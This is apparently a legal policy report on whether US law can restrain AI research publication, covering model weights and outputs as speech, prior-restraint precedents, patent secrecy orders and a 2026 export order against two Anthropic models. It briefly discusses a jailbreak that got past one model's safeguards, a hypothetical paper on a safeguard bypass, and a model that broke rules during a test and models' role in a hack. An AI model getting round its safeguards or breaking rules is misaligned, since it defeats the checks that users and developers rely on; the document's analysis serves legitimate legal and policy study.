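Weights are much harder to defend as protected speech. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper. The plans communicate ideas among architects and engineers, but the First Amendment does not protect the building's working parts. They argue that weights do not communicate ideas between people, and that even specialists largely cannot explain how weights work. They conclude that weights are like object code, which they believe the Ninth Circuit refused to protect.

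That last step misreads *Bernstein*, because the panel did not decide whether object code is speech, and *Corley* later held that it can be. *Corley* also undermines the argument that parameters are unprotected because people can't read them, since the court considered it irrelevant how easily people can understand a work. The argument that nobody discusses parameters individually is also weak, because the First Amendment protects digital photographs even though nobody discusses them pixel by pixel.

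The best reply to Mark and Scher also argues that scientists use weights to communicate. Researchers examine weights to find out which internal features produce a behavior, and they publish them so that others can repeat the work. A scientist who releases weights for that purpose is addressing other scientists, as the programmers in *Corley* addressed other programmers.

People can see a photograph as soon as a screen displays it, but most people who download a model's weights want to run the model. Nelson's dissent therefore fits weights better than it fitted Snuffle, so a court could accept that weights are speech and still uphold a rule aimed at what the model can do. Defense Distributed, which publishes files for printing guns, has raised a similar problem under the export rules.

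Establishing that the material is protected speech would help researchers most against a licence requirement, because Fletcher applied the rules on prior restraint without asking whether the government had targeted content. A small model that a research group trained to demonstrate one kind of misbehavior would make a better test case than a leading commercial model, because it is much easier to present as a scientific exhibit. Like Bernstein, the group should collect statements from colleagues who study such files.

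### Access and outputs

Access to a running model is a service, and a government that limits a service is usually regulating commerce. Limiting access raises a free-speech question mainly because customers lose the model's answers, so whether access is protected depends a good deal on whether those answers are speech.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody with constitutional rights is speaking when a model answers a question. The model has no rights, and its developer built a system that can produce almost any statement, including many that the developer never thought of and would reject. The user asked the question but did not write the answer. Salib accepts that rules about outputs can interfere with people's reading and speaking, so he would still apply the First Amendment, though less strictly.

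The strongest argument for protection is based on the listener's interest in hearing the speech. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Mark and Scher cite, notes that the Supreme Court has protected speech by foreign propagandists and by the dead because living Americans benefit from hearing it. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), written for the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, develops this argument using two cases. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda by mail. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it refused to let a city hold a bookseller responsible for the content of every book in his shop, because he would have stocked fewer books and the public would have had less to read. A rule that makes an AI developer cautious could deprive users of lawful information in the same way.

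These precedents involve propaganda and books written by people, so they leave open whether AI output is protected. Barthold tries to close this gap by arguing that developers exercise editorial control when they select training data and set guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media platforms arrange their users' posts. But in that case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a platform that leaves its decisions to an AI system is making an expressive choice.

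Mark and Scher take a position in between. They expect courts to treat a model as a tool and to protect the person who speaks through it, even when the output differs from what that person intended. This approach works well for a speech that a user requests, reads and delivers, but less well for an AI agent that writes and sends messages for hours unsupervised. Mark and Scher concede that users may have less control as models improve.

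In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech. A mother had sued the company behind Character.AI after her teenage son took his own life following conversations with one of its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. The judge refused to dismiss it, writing that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she did not rule that it wasn't. She also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive information. The case later settled, as Barthold notes, so the court never gave a final answer.

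This dispute need not affect most research papers. When researchers select a transcript, print it and comment on it, they are the speakers, just as a biologist is the speaker when she publishes a photograph of cells. The proof that a model found for Manuscript A and the logs in Manuscript C, the paper about a model that broke rules during a test, are protected on this basis. Salib's objection applies to the live answers that a developer's model gives to the public.

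The table applies these distinctions to the three manuscripts and to some material their authors might release with them. "Full" protection means a rule aimed at content must survive strict scrutiny.

| Manuscript | Component | Likely protection | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: attack on a cipher | Explanation, equations and proof | Full | Researchers are communicating a scientific result, even if a model found it |
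| A | Account of how the researchers got the model to find the attack | Full | It is prose about method |
| A | Demonstration code, if released | Speech, with intermediate scrutiny for rules aimed at its function | *Junger* and *Corley* |
| B: safeguard bypass | Description of the weakness and the success rate | Full | Readers learn a fact and receive no working tool |
| B | Working prompt in ordinary language | Probably full | It is readable text, though the government can argue that users need not understand it |
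| B | Script that generates and submits bypasses, if released | Speech, with intermediate scrutiny for rules aimed at its function | It works without a reader, as DeCSS did |
| C: model that broke rules | Analysis of the incident | Full | It is scientific and often political speech |
| C | Logs | Probably full | The authors chose to publish them, though privacy law may limit personal data |
| C | Weights of the tested model, if released | Uncertain and probably weak | Most recipients would run the model, though some would study it |
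| C | Access for outside researchers, if offered | Weak | It is mainly a service, and the status of live outputs is unsettled |

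## Test an order or secrecy rule that forbids publication in the United States

Researchers have the strongest legal position when the government tries to stop a paper before anyone has read it. American courts presume against such an order, and the government needs evidence about the particular paper to overcome that presumption. It has rarely produced enough against a publisher. Its best-known success was an order against a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but the case ended before a higher court could rule on the order. The European Court of Human Rights examines these orders closely but does not presume against them.

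### The troopship exception

The rule against prior restraints comes from a dispute over a Minneapolis scandal sheet. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Near v. Minnesota*, the *Saturday Press* attacked the city's police chief, who had stopped vendors from selling it, in October 1927, and the county attorney went to court to shut it down. A state law let judges close a newspaper as a public nuisance if it regularly printed malicious or defamatory material. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). The law allowed a publisher to defend himself by proving that his articles were true and his motives good, but the Court held that this defense did not justify the law.

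Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes accepted a few exceptions, including obscenity and incitement to violence. Under the exception that matters for research, a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops. An enemy who learns a sailing date can sink the ship, and punishing the newspaper afterwards cannot undo the deaths. Lawyers still argue national security cases by comparing the publication to a troopship's sailing date.

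### Justice Stewart's sentence

In 1971 *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam, and the government asked the courts to stop them from printing it. The U.S. Supreme Court (1971) refused by six votes to three in *New York Times v. United States*. In a short joint opinion, the majority repeated the presumption against prior restraints and concluded that the government had not overcome it, without explaining what would have been enough. Each of the nine justices also wrote a separate opinion.

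The test comes from a sentence that Justice Potter Stewart wrote in an opinion joined only by Justice Byron White, and which later became the standard. Stewart agreed with the government that some of the documents should stay secret, but he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its ...". Mark and Scher cite the sentence as if it came from the joint opinion, a common shortcut.

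The shortcut is defensible because five of the nine justices would have rejected any order that failed Stewart's test. Besides Stewart and White, these were Hugo Black and William Douglas, who thought that judges could not forbid newspapers to publish, and William Brennan, who would have required proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. When no single opinion has a majority, American courts generally follow the narrowest ground that supports the result, and most treat Stewart's opinion as that ground.

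White voted against the order even though he was confident that publishing the documents would do substantial damage. But he and Stewart left open how courts should treat an order that Congress had expressly authorized in suitably limited terms. The test is therefore firmest when the government tries to block publication of AI research without such a statute. White added that newspapers could still be prosecuted after publishing, even on facts that would not justify an order in advance.

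An author can base an argument on each requirement in Stewart's sentence. "Surely" rules out guesses. Harm that depends on many later decisions by other people is hard to call "direct," and harm that might happen in ten years is hard to call "immediate." Harm from a jailbreak may not be "irreparable" if the developer can block the method next week.

### Questions from a murder trial

In October 1975 police found six members of one family murdered in Sutherland, Nebraska, a town of about 850 people. To protect the suspect's right to an impartial jury, a judge barred news organizations from reporting his confession and other incriminating facts until the court had chosen a jury. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned the order.

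Chief Justice Warren Burger used appeals judge Learned Hand's formula, which weighs the gravity of a harm, discounted by its improbability, against the loss of free speech. Burger then considered how the publicity would affect jurors, whether milder measures could protect the trial, and whether the order would work.

The Nebraska order failed every part of the test except the gravity of the harm. The trial judge had found only that publicity *could* affect the jury, which Burger considered speculative. Nobody had shown that moving the trial, postponing it or questioning jurors carefully would be inadequate. Publishers elsewhere might be beyond the court's reach, and people in such a small town would spread rumors that could do more damage than accurate news. The order's ban on reporting any facts "strongly implicative" of the suspect was also too vague and too broad.

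The Court did not excuse the order for being temporary. Burger noted that editors often delay a story to verify it, but he distinguished this from a delay imposed by government. A rule that makes researchers wait 90 days is therefore still a prior restraint, although it is easier to defend than a permanent ban because it is milder.

According to a paper on the Nebraska Supreme Court's website, many commentators expected Burger's test to rule out nearly all prior restraints on the press. Because the case was about jurors, a judge in a national security case would have to combine its questions with Stewart's test, and the two fit together well. White had already raised the question of effectiveness in 1971, when he doubted that an order could prevent the damage after so many people had obtained the documents.

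### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, set out to show that an outsider could work out the principle of the hydrogen bomb. He finished his article for *The Progressive* in February 1979, and the magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that the article contained secret data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March. The next day Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication.

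The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act. Under the Act's born-secret rule, all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is "Restricted Data" until the government declassifies it. A person may not disclose this data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. The government can ask a court for an injunction to prevent disclosure.

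Warren, of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, explained his 26 March decision in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. The government conceded that some of it was, but said that the core had never appeared in print and that assembling scattered facts could itself be a dangerous disclosure. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics who had worked on American nuclear weapons, supported the government in an affidavit. Scientists supporting the magazine argued that an independent panel might well conclude that competent physicists could deduce the secret from public documents. According to their affidavit, printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic idea took up eleven lines of the manuscript.

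Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He cited French physicists in the 1930s who overlooked a basic feature of the chain reaction, an error that no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He also saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

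His main reason was what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would seriously infringe press freedom, but somebody could correct the error later. If he wrongly ruled against the government, he might help bring about a nuclear war. He compared the technical details to troop movements in wartime and concluded that they fell within the exception in *Near*. He proposed mediation by two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. The parties did not agree, and he issued the injunction the same day.

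The magazine soon had new evidence. Two government reports about the bomb had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake. The government admitted that one of them revealed all three key concepts. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, said in a talk broadcast by Minnesota Public Radio (1979) that a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter had also searched public libraries and published what he found.

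In June the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin nevertheless refused to lift the injunction. Warren held that accidentally declassifying the reports did not put them in the public domain, and he considered the newspaper's account too speculative to confirm anything. He could not tell whether foreign scientists had read the reports.

The government dropped the case after the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter that described the bomb's design. *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*.

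### Why the ruling is weak authority

Government lawyers cite *Progressive* because, as Mark and Scher note, it is the only case that directly tested the born-secret rule against the First Amendment. But it was a preliminary decision by one trial judge that binds no other court, and the appeals court never decided whether he was right.

Warren also softened the test. He attributed it to "two Justices" and repeated most of Stewart's adjectives but left out "surely". One of his central findings was that the article "could" reduce the time some countries needed to build a hydrogen bomb. Three years earlier, the Supreme Court had found the same word inadequate when the trial judge in Nebraska used it. A faster weapons programme in an unnamed country is also a less immediate harm than the sinking of a ship already at sea.

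The disparity of risk is a more serious argument, and people who want to restrict AI research would probably make it too. If a judge considers only the size of the worst outcome, any frightening possibility can outweigh the certain loss of free speech. Hand's formula prevents this by discounting the harm by its improbability, so a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths counts as one expected death. In *Nebraska Press*, the justices had little doubt that an unfair trial would be a grave harm, but they overturned the order because nobody had shown that the harm was likely enough.

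*Progressive* does help a government that has a statute. Warren called the statute the most vital difference from the Pentagon Papers case, and it addresses White's reservation. Warren added that he would have granted the injunction without a statute, but that position is much harder to reconcile with the votes in 1971.

### Secrecy orders on patent applications

Congress has also allowed secrecy orders that no judge approves in advance. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must keep an application secret and withhold the patent if the head of an interested agency decides that disclosure would be "detrimental to national security". The order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. A patent office notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes three types of order. One prevents unlawful exports, another makes the applicant treat the invention like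 other classified material, and a general type covers the remaining cases.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the patent office's figures. "Private inventors" here means people who developed an invention without government support. Secrecy orders imposed on them are known as "John Doe" orders.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
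|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

The only fiscal 2025 figures found for this report come from a video, *Your patent sucks*, whose speaker gives 6,543 secrecy orders in force and 18 new ones on private inventors. Most inventions under these orders seem to have military uses, but the Federation of American Scientists (2018) pointed out that the government has not released its current criteria.

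In 1978 the government used the Act to bar George Davida, an academic who had applied to patent a device for encrypting data, from disclosing his own work, under threat of a fine or prison. It later withdrew the order, so no court ruled on it. Nobody had successfully challenged such an order by 2007, when agencies imposed 53 on private inventors. The Federation of American Scientists called orders on private inventors a constitutional anomaly because they appear to infringe private speech.

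That description seems right. A finding that disclosure would be "detrimental" is far weaker than a finding of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The government's best reply is that the inventor applied for a patent and accepted the conditions. But the order also prevents the inventor from publishing work that needed no permission before the application. An inventor can claim compensation, which makes a free speech lawsuit less attractive.

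The Act does not reach a paper if nobody applies for a patent on the method it describes. Manuscript A, which describes an attack on a cipher, would come under the Act only if someone applied for a patent on that attack. The Act therefore gives the government no general power over AI research, and the government would need a new law to get that power.

### A law that classified AI research

Mark and Scher consider such a law, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. Congress would authorize certain agencies to classify AI research, including work done outside government, and publishing that research would have the same consequences as publishing other classified information. They compare advances in algorithms to nuclear science. They think the policy is sound, so their doubts about its legality deserve particular attention.

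In September 2025, Mark and Scher argued that enforcing the law would be a classic prior restraint, an outright government ban on publishing private speech. The government would have to meet Stewart's test with hard evidence. In *Progressive*, it could point to the known power of the bomb, but Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI. They concluded that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival.

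Their conclusion holds for researchers who have made no promise to the government. People with security clearances are in a weaker position because courts enforce the secrecy agreements they sign, as they did against the former CIA officer Frank Snepp. A law limited to the government's own laboratories, its contractors and their classified material would probably survive, but it would miss much of the research that worries officials, which is done by private companies and universities.

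Defenders of a broader law would start with White's reservation and argue that a statute would show that Congress had investigated the danger and chosen to authorize injunctions. But White wanted the authorization to be "appropriately limited", which is hard to achieve for AI research. Congress could define a secret about the design of atomic weapons fairly narrowly, but a training method that makes a model better at finding software flaws may also make it better at repairing them or writing a tax program. A law that covered every such method would suppress a great deal of harmless science, and one that covered only "dangerous" methods would leave researchers unsure which methods were prohibited.

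Congress could try to avoid these problems by making researchers ask for permission to publish, but the law would also need the procedural safeguards that courts require of licences. Bernstein won in the trial court over his cipher largely because the export rules lacked those safeguards.

### The evidence since 2025

Mark and Scher's remark about the lack of evidence is now out of date. A government lawyer could cite the Hugging Face hack and the cryptographic findings of 2026, instead of relying on forecasts, to show that AI models can cause harm or discover something dangerous.

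But most of this evidence concerns the danger of running a model, and a prior restraint requires evidence that publishing a paper is dangerous. The models' actions caused the hack, and a report explaining it may help other companies prevent another. To block publication of a finding about an alignment failure, the government would have to show that readers could use it to cause direct and immediate damage. Otherwise a judge may suspect that the government only wants to avoid embarrassment, and Douglas wrote in the Pentagon Papers case that the First Amendment's main purpose was to stop governments from suppressing embarrassing information.

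The cryptographic findings are much better evidence for an order. A paper with a complete, practical attack on a cipher that banks or hospitals still use could let a reader cause harm within days, and nobody could make stolen data secret again. Publishing it is probably the closest AI research could come to publishing a troopship's sailing date. An order against that paper would have a real chance of being upheld, especially if it covered only the method and ended when users had replaced the cipher.

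The researchers would still point to the NSA's joint notice, in which the agencies reported no immediate and widespread threat. The government could answer that the agencies made that assessment while the methods were secret, and that publication would change it. A judge should take this answer seriously but ask for technical evidence, including how long the attack takes, what equipment it needs and which systems are vulnerable.

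Jailbreak findings are harder to classify. The developer can usually block a working prompt, so giving it advance notice is an obvious measure milder than a ban. If the model's weights are public, nobody can repair every copy, but anyone with modest skills can often remove the safeguards by retraining the model, so suppressing one prompt prevents less harm.

The new evidence therefore strengthens the case for a narrow order against a particular paper much more than the case for a law that classifies a whole field. To justify such a law, Congress would have to show why it needs to silence thousands of researchers to prevent damage that only a few papers could cause.

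### Findings that other people already have

Even if the danger is grave, an order can fail because the information is already available and suppressing one copy would protect nobody. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Douglas noted that many sets of the documents were in circulation and that the President had sent one to Congress.

*Progressive* is the main obstacle for authors who rely on this argument, because Warren decided that reports on a library shelf were not legally public. He took the rule from *Knopf v. Colby* (1975), in which an appeals court held that classified information becomes public only when officials disclose it. But the writers in that case were former government employees who had signed secrecy agreements. It makes sense to enforce such agreements even after a secret has leaked, since readers will believe an insider who confirms a rumor. Morland had signed no such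 agreement, and neither have most AI researchers, so courts should not extend the rule to them.

Warren's point about assembling scattered facts is better. A paper that combines twenty results may save an attacker months of work even if each result is already public. The government would have to prove how much time the paper saves. That will become harder as AI models get better at searching and combining publications, because an attacker could ask a model for the same synthesis.

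Independent rediscovery weakens the government's case for an order, even if the second laboratory keeps the attack secret. Publication could still cause damage, but the rediscovery makes it likely that other groups have found the attack or soon will, so an order would keep it secret for less time. The order would also bind only the authors in court and the people working with them, not a laboratory in another country. OpenAI and Anthropic reached their cryptographic findings separately, so a judge would want to know why an order against one of them would keep the methods secret for long.

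Researchers should therefore collect dated evidence of what was public when the government asked for the order, such as earlier papers, forum posts and working copies of a prompt. Evidence that outsiders reproduced the result from public sources would be particularly persuasive, but the reproduction could also cause a leak, so researchers should show it to the judge under seal.

### The text and length of the order

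Many orders also have avoidable drafting defects. The Nebraska order used a phrase that reporters could not apply with confidence, and an AI order that banned "information that advances dangerous capabilities" would be worse. The government did better in *Progressive*, where it identified the passages it wanted removed. Even so, Knoll complained in his talk that he could not discuss the article's contents or confirm or deny what other publications had printed. The order therefore made it hard for him to explain the case to the public.

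The lack of a time limit is another common defect. Secrecy orders on patents can continue for decades through annual renewals, and a preliminary injunction normally lasts until trial. An order about an AI finding should end on a fixed date unless the government proves again that the danger remains, because the danger can pass once developers repair a model or users replace a cipher. An end date doesn't make up for a lack of evidence. Brennan objected even to an order that lasts only while the judge studies the evidence, and Burger concluded from the Pentagon Papers case that the government's burden is no lighter for a temporary restraint.

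The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a campaign group, notes that lower courts still try to gag the press although the Supreme Court has consistently rejected prior restraints for nearly 100 years. An author who receives such an order should appeal at once rather than ignore it, because in most American courts a person who disobeys an injunction can go to prison for contempt even if a higher court later finds the injunction unconstitutional. *The Progressive* obeyed its injunction for more than six months, and its article appeared only after another newspaper had printed the secret.

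## Test a licence or an export control

A licence rule makes the author persuade an official and wait for an answer before publishing, whereas an injunction requires the government to persuade a judge. The American licence rules most likely to affect AI research are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These rules cover almost nothing that researchers publish openly. In June 2026, however, the department used them to take two AI models offline for 18 days, after researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of the models.

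### How export rules reach knowledge

The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. Sharing a drawing or having a conversation can therefore require a licence. A person exports technology by sending it abroad, or by "releasing" it to a foreign person inside the United States, for example by explaining it or letting that person inspect something that reveals it. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export, because the rules treat it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A professor in Boston who shows controlled designs to a doctoral student from Beijing has probably exported technology to China. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

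Most technology can be exported to most destinations without a licence. BIS publishes a list of controlled items, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), BIS is using these letters more often and has sent them to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the letters usually concern particular customers and that the government doesn't publish them.

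### Published information and fundamental research

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through open science. Shortly before a 1982 optical engineering conference in San Diego, the Defense Department objected to unclassified papers, and authors withdrew more than a hundred of them. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported the same year that the Soviet Union had acquired a lot of American technology, but very little of it through open scientific communication.

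President Reagan set federal policy on restricting fundamental research in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government should classify the work. It should not restrict unclassified work of this kind unless a statute provides for it.

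The export rules apply the same idea through two exclusions. Section 734.7 excludes unclassified technology and software that has been published, meaning made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting a file on a public website is enough. Section 734.8 excludes technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Applied work and company work can qualify, but the researchers must not have accepted restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons. A funder may still check a draft for the funder's confidential information or for patentable inventions.

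These exclusions may not be permanent. Another president could revoke NSDD-189, and the 2018 Act lets Commerce change its regulations without the usual public consultation. If the exclusions were removed, the First Amendment would be an author's main defence, as it was for Daniel Bernstein when export officials put his cipher under export controls.

### What an AI author may publish without a licence

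The exclusions protect open publication better than private sharing, so the answer often depends on what an author plans to do with the result.

| Act | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Posting a paper on a public website or presenting it at an open conference | No | The information is published |
| Sending a draft to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers | No, if the author intends to publish | The published-information exclusion covers submission |
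| Discussing unpublished results with foreign colleagues | No, if the work is fundamental research | A promise to withhold results can end this protection |
| Reporting a software flaw and a working exploit to the people who can fix it | Usually not | The controls on hacking technology exempt vulnerability disclosure |
| Posting source code for encryption | No | The author must e-mail Commerce and the NSA if the cryptography is non-standard |
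| Posting model weights for anyone to download | Probably not | Published software is outside the rules |
| Sending a method the author means to keep secret to a colleague abroad | Perhaps | It depends on the control list, the destination and the recipient |

The control list includes some technology for breaking encryption. Under the last row, a company that keeps an attack on a widely used cipher secret may need a licence before its own foreign employees can work on the details. If it published the attack, it would have no export problem. The companies that withheld their cryptographic findings in December 2026 would therefore need to consider which employees may see them.

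An "is informed" letter can only cover items that are subject to the regulations, so BIS cannot use one to control a paper that is already public. It would also struggle to control a draft that the authors clearly intend to publish. Authors who expect trouble should keep dated evidence of that intention, such as a submission plan, and avoid giving anyone a veto over publication.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

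On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organizations could use it, to defend their software. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The government received their report before the public had heard of it.

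On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg story reprinted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" the company needed a licence before exporting either of two models to any country or to any foreign person "wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

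Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been evaluating the models, lost access too. Scientists could still write about the models under the order but could no longer study them.

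On 26 June Lutnick told Anthropic that a list of trusted partners could use Mythos 5 without a licence, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Fable 5 stayed offline. The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique. It also committed to giving the government early access to future models and reporting significant jailbreaks quickly.

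### Two accounts of the danger

The government never published its evidence, but officials described their reasons to the press. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyberweapon operable, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An unnamed senior official said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company had not taken the government's concerns seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

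Anthropic disputed the danger as well as the history. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. At that point the government had given it only verbal evidence. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Amazon's prompts had led the model to find several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, three less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried on the exploit reproduced it.

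The company did this testing itself and had an enormous commercial interest in the result, but the testing is specific enough for others to check. Outside experts also supported the result. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and described the prompts as defensive security work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order.

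Anthropic's best argument is the comparison with other models, because banning one model does little good if people can get the same help from eight others. The comparison doesn't fully address the government's possible fear that the same technique would unlock the much stronger abilities of Mythos 5, though Anthropic says it did not. The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests. If the technique was as minor as Anthropic maintains, those extra refusals bring users little added safety.

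The dispute also shows a risk of reporting jailbreaks to the authorities. A researcher may do so because it seems more responsible than publishing the method, but officials may respond by shutting down the model.

### Did Commerce have the authority?

Most commentators agreed that no earlier administration had used export law this way. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, nevertheless considered the authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He began with model weights, which fit the definition of technology most easily. A control on weights could reach Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary customers, because the weights never leave the company's servers.

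To apply export controls to customers, the government could argue that some of the model's answers count as technology, since a working plan for a cyberattack might be information necessary to use a controlled hacking tool. It could then defend a blanket ban as a precaution, on the grounds that the model's safeguards are unreliable. Rozenshtein wrote before the letter was published, and the letter does not mention individual answers.

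The main objection is that using a model does not "release" it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or source code. In 2016 BIS explained that the ability to access technology isn't a release, because that ability alone does not reveal the technology. The regulations also exclude machine-readable object code from deemed exports, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. But distillation is also laborious, and the possibility of recovering source code through laborious work has never been enough to bring object code within the rule.

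The department's past practice also counts against it. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export unless it transfers technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and would hardly be needed if the bureau already had that power.

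The order's geographic scope is even harder to defend. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But that worry does not easily explain why the order also excluded a Canadian programmer and a British government laboratory.

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software, since anyone could use Fable 5. This objection is weaker, because the exclusion requires that people be able to pass on what they receive, and Anthropic offered a service while keeping the software to itself. The argument works better against Commerce's theory that each answer transferred technology. Under that theory, Anthropic was offering the technology to any member of the public who paid, which begins to look like publication. Even then, the company's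 terms limit what customers may do with the answers, and the argument wouldn't help Mythos 5, which the public couldn't use.

I expect a court would decide against the order on the question of release, without needing to reach the First Amendment, but no court has ruled on it.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, filed a suit in the federal trial court in Washington that could have settled the matter. The company had built its product on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada. It asked the judge to cancel the order and announced that it would seek a preliminary injunction. Anthropic did not join the suit.

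Legion argues that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act, the Administrative Procedure Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). The sanctions claim relies on a rule that stops the president from using sanctions to restrict "informational materials". Lutnick did not rely on the sanctions statute, so that rule probably doesn't help Legion. The Administrative Procedure Act claim also faces an obstacle, because Congress exempted export control decisions from most of that law, including its provisions on judicial review. Legion's best argument is therefore that Commerce regulated something the 2018 Act does not cover.

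A week later the department withdrew the order. By early December the press had reported no ruling. The government's obvious response is that the dispute is moot, since a judge can't cancel an order that no longer exists. Legion could cite *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List after the government had taken him off it, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on for the same reasons. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, may have helped Legion here. According to S&P Global, he said at a House hearing in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the administration's voluntary review process.

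### Conditions for licensing speech

The Supreme Court set out the rules for speech licences in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Court reversed the conviction because the system gave exhibitors too little protection. It held that a censor must either issue the licence or go to court within a specified brief period, and must prove there that the film is unprotected. The court must then decide promptly. One earlier exhibitor had waited six months to win on appeal, and most films are worth little after that long.

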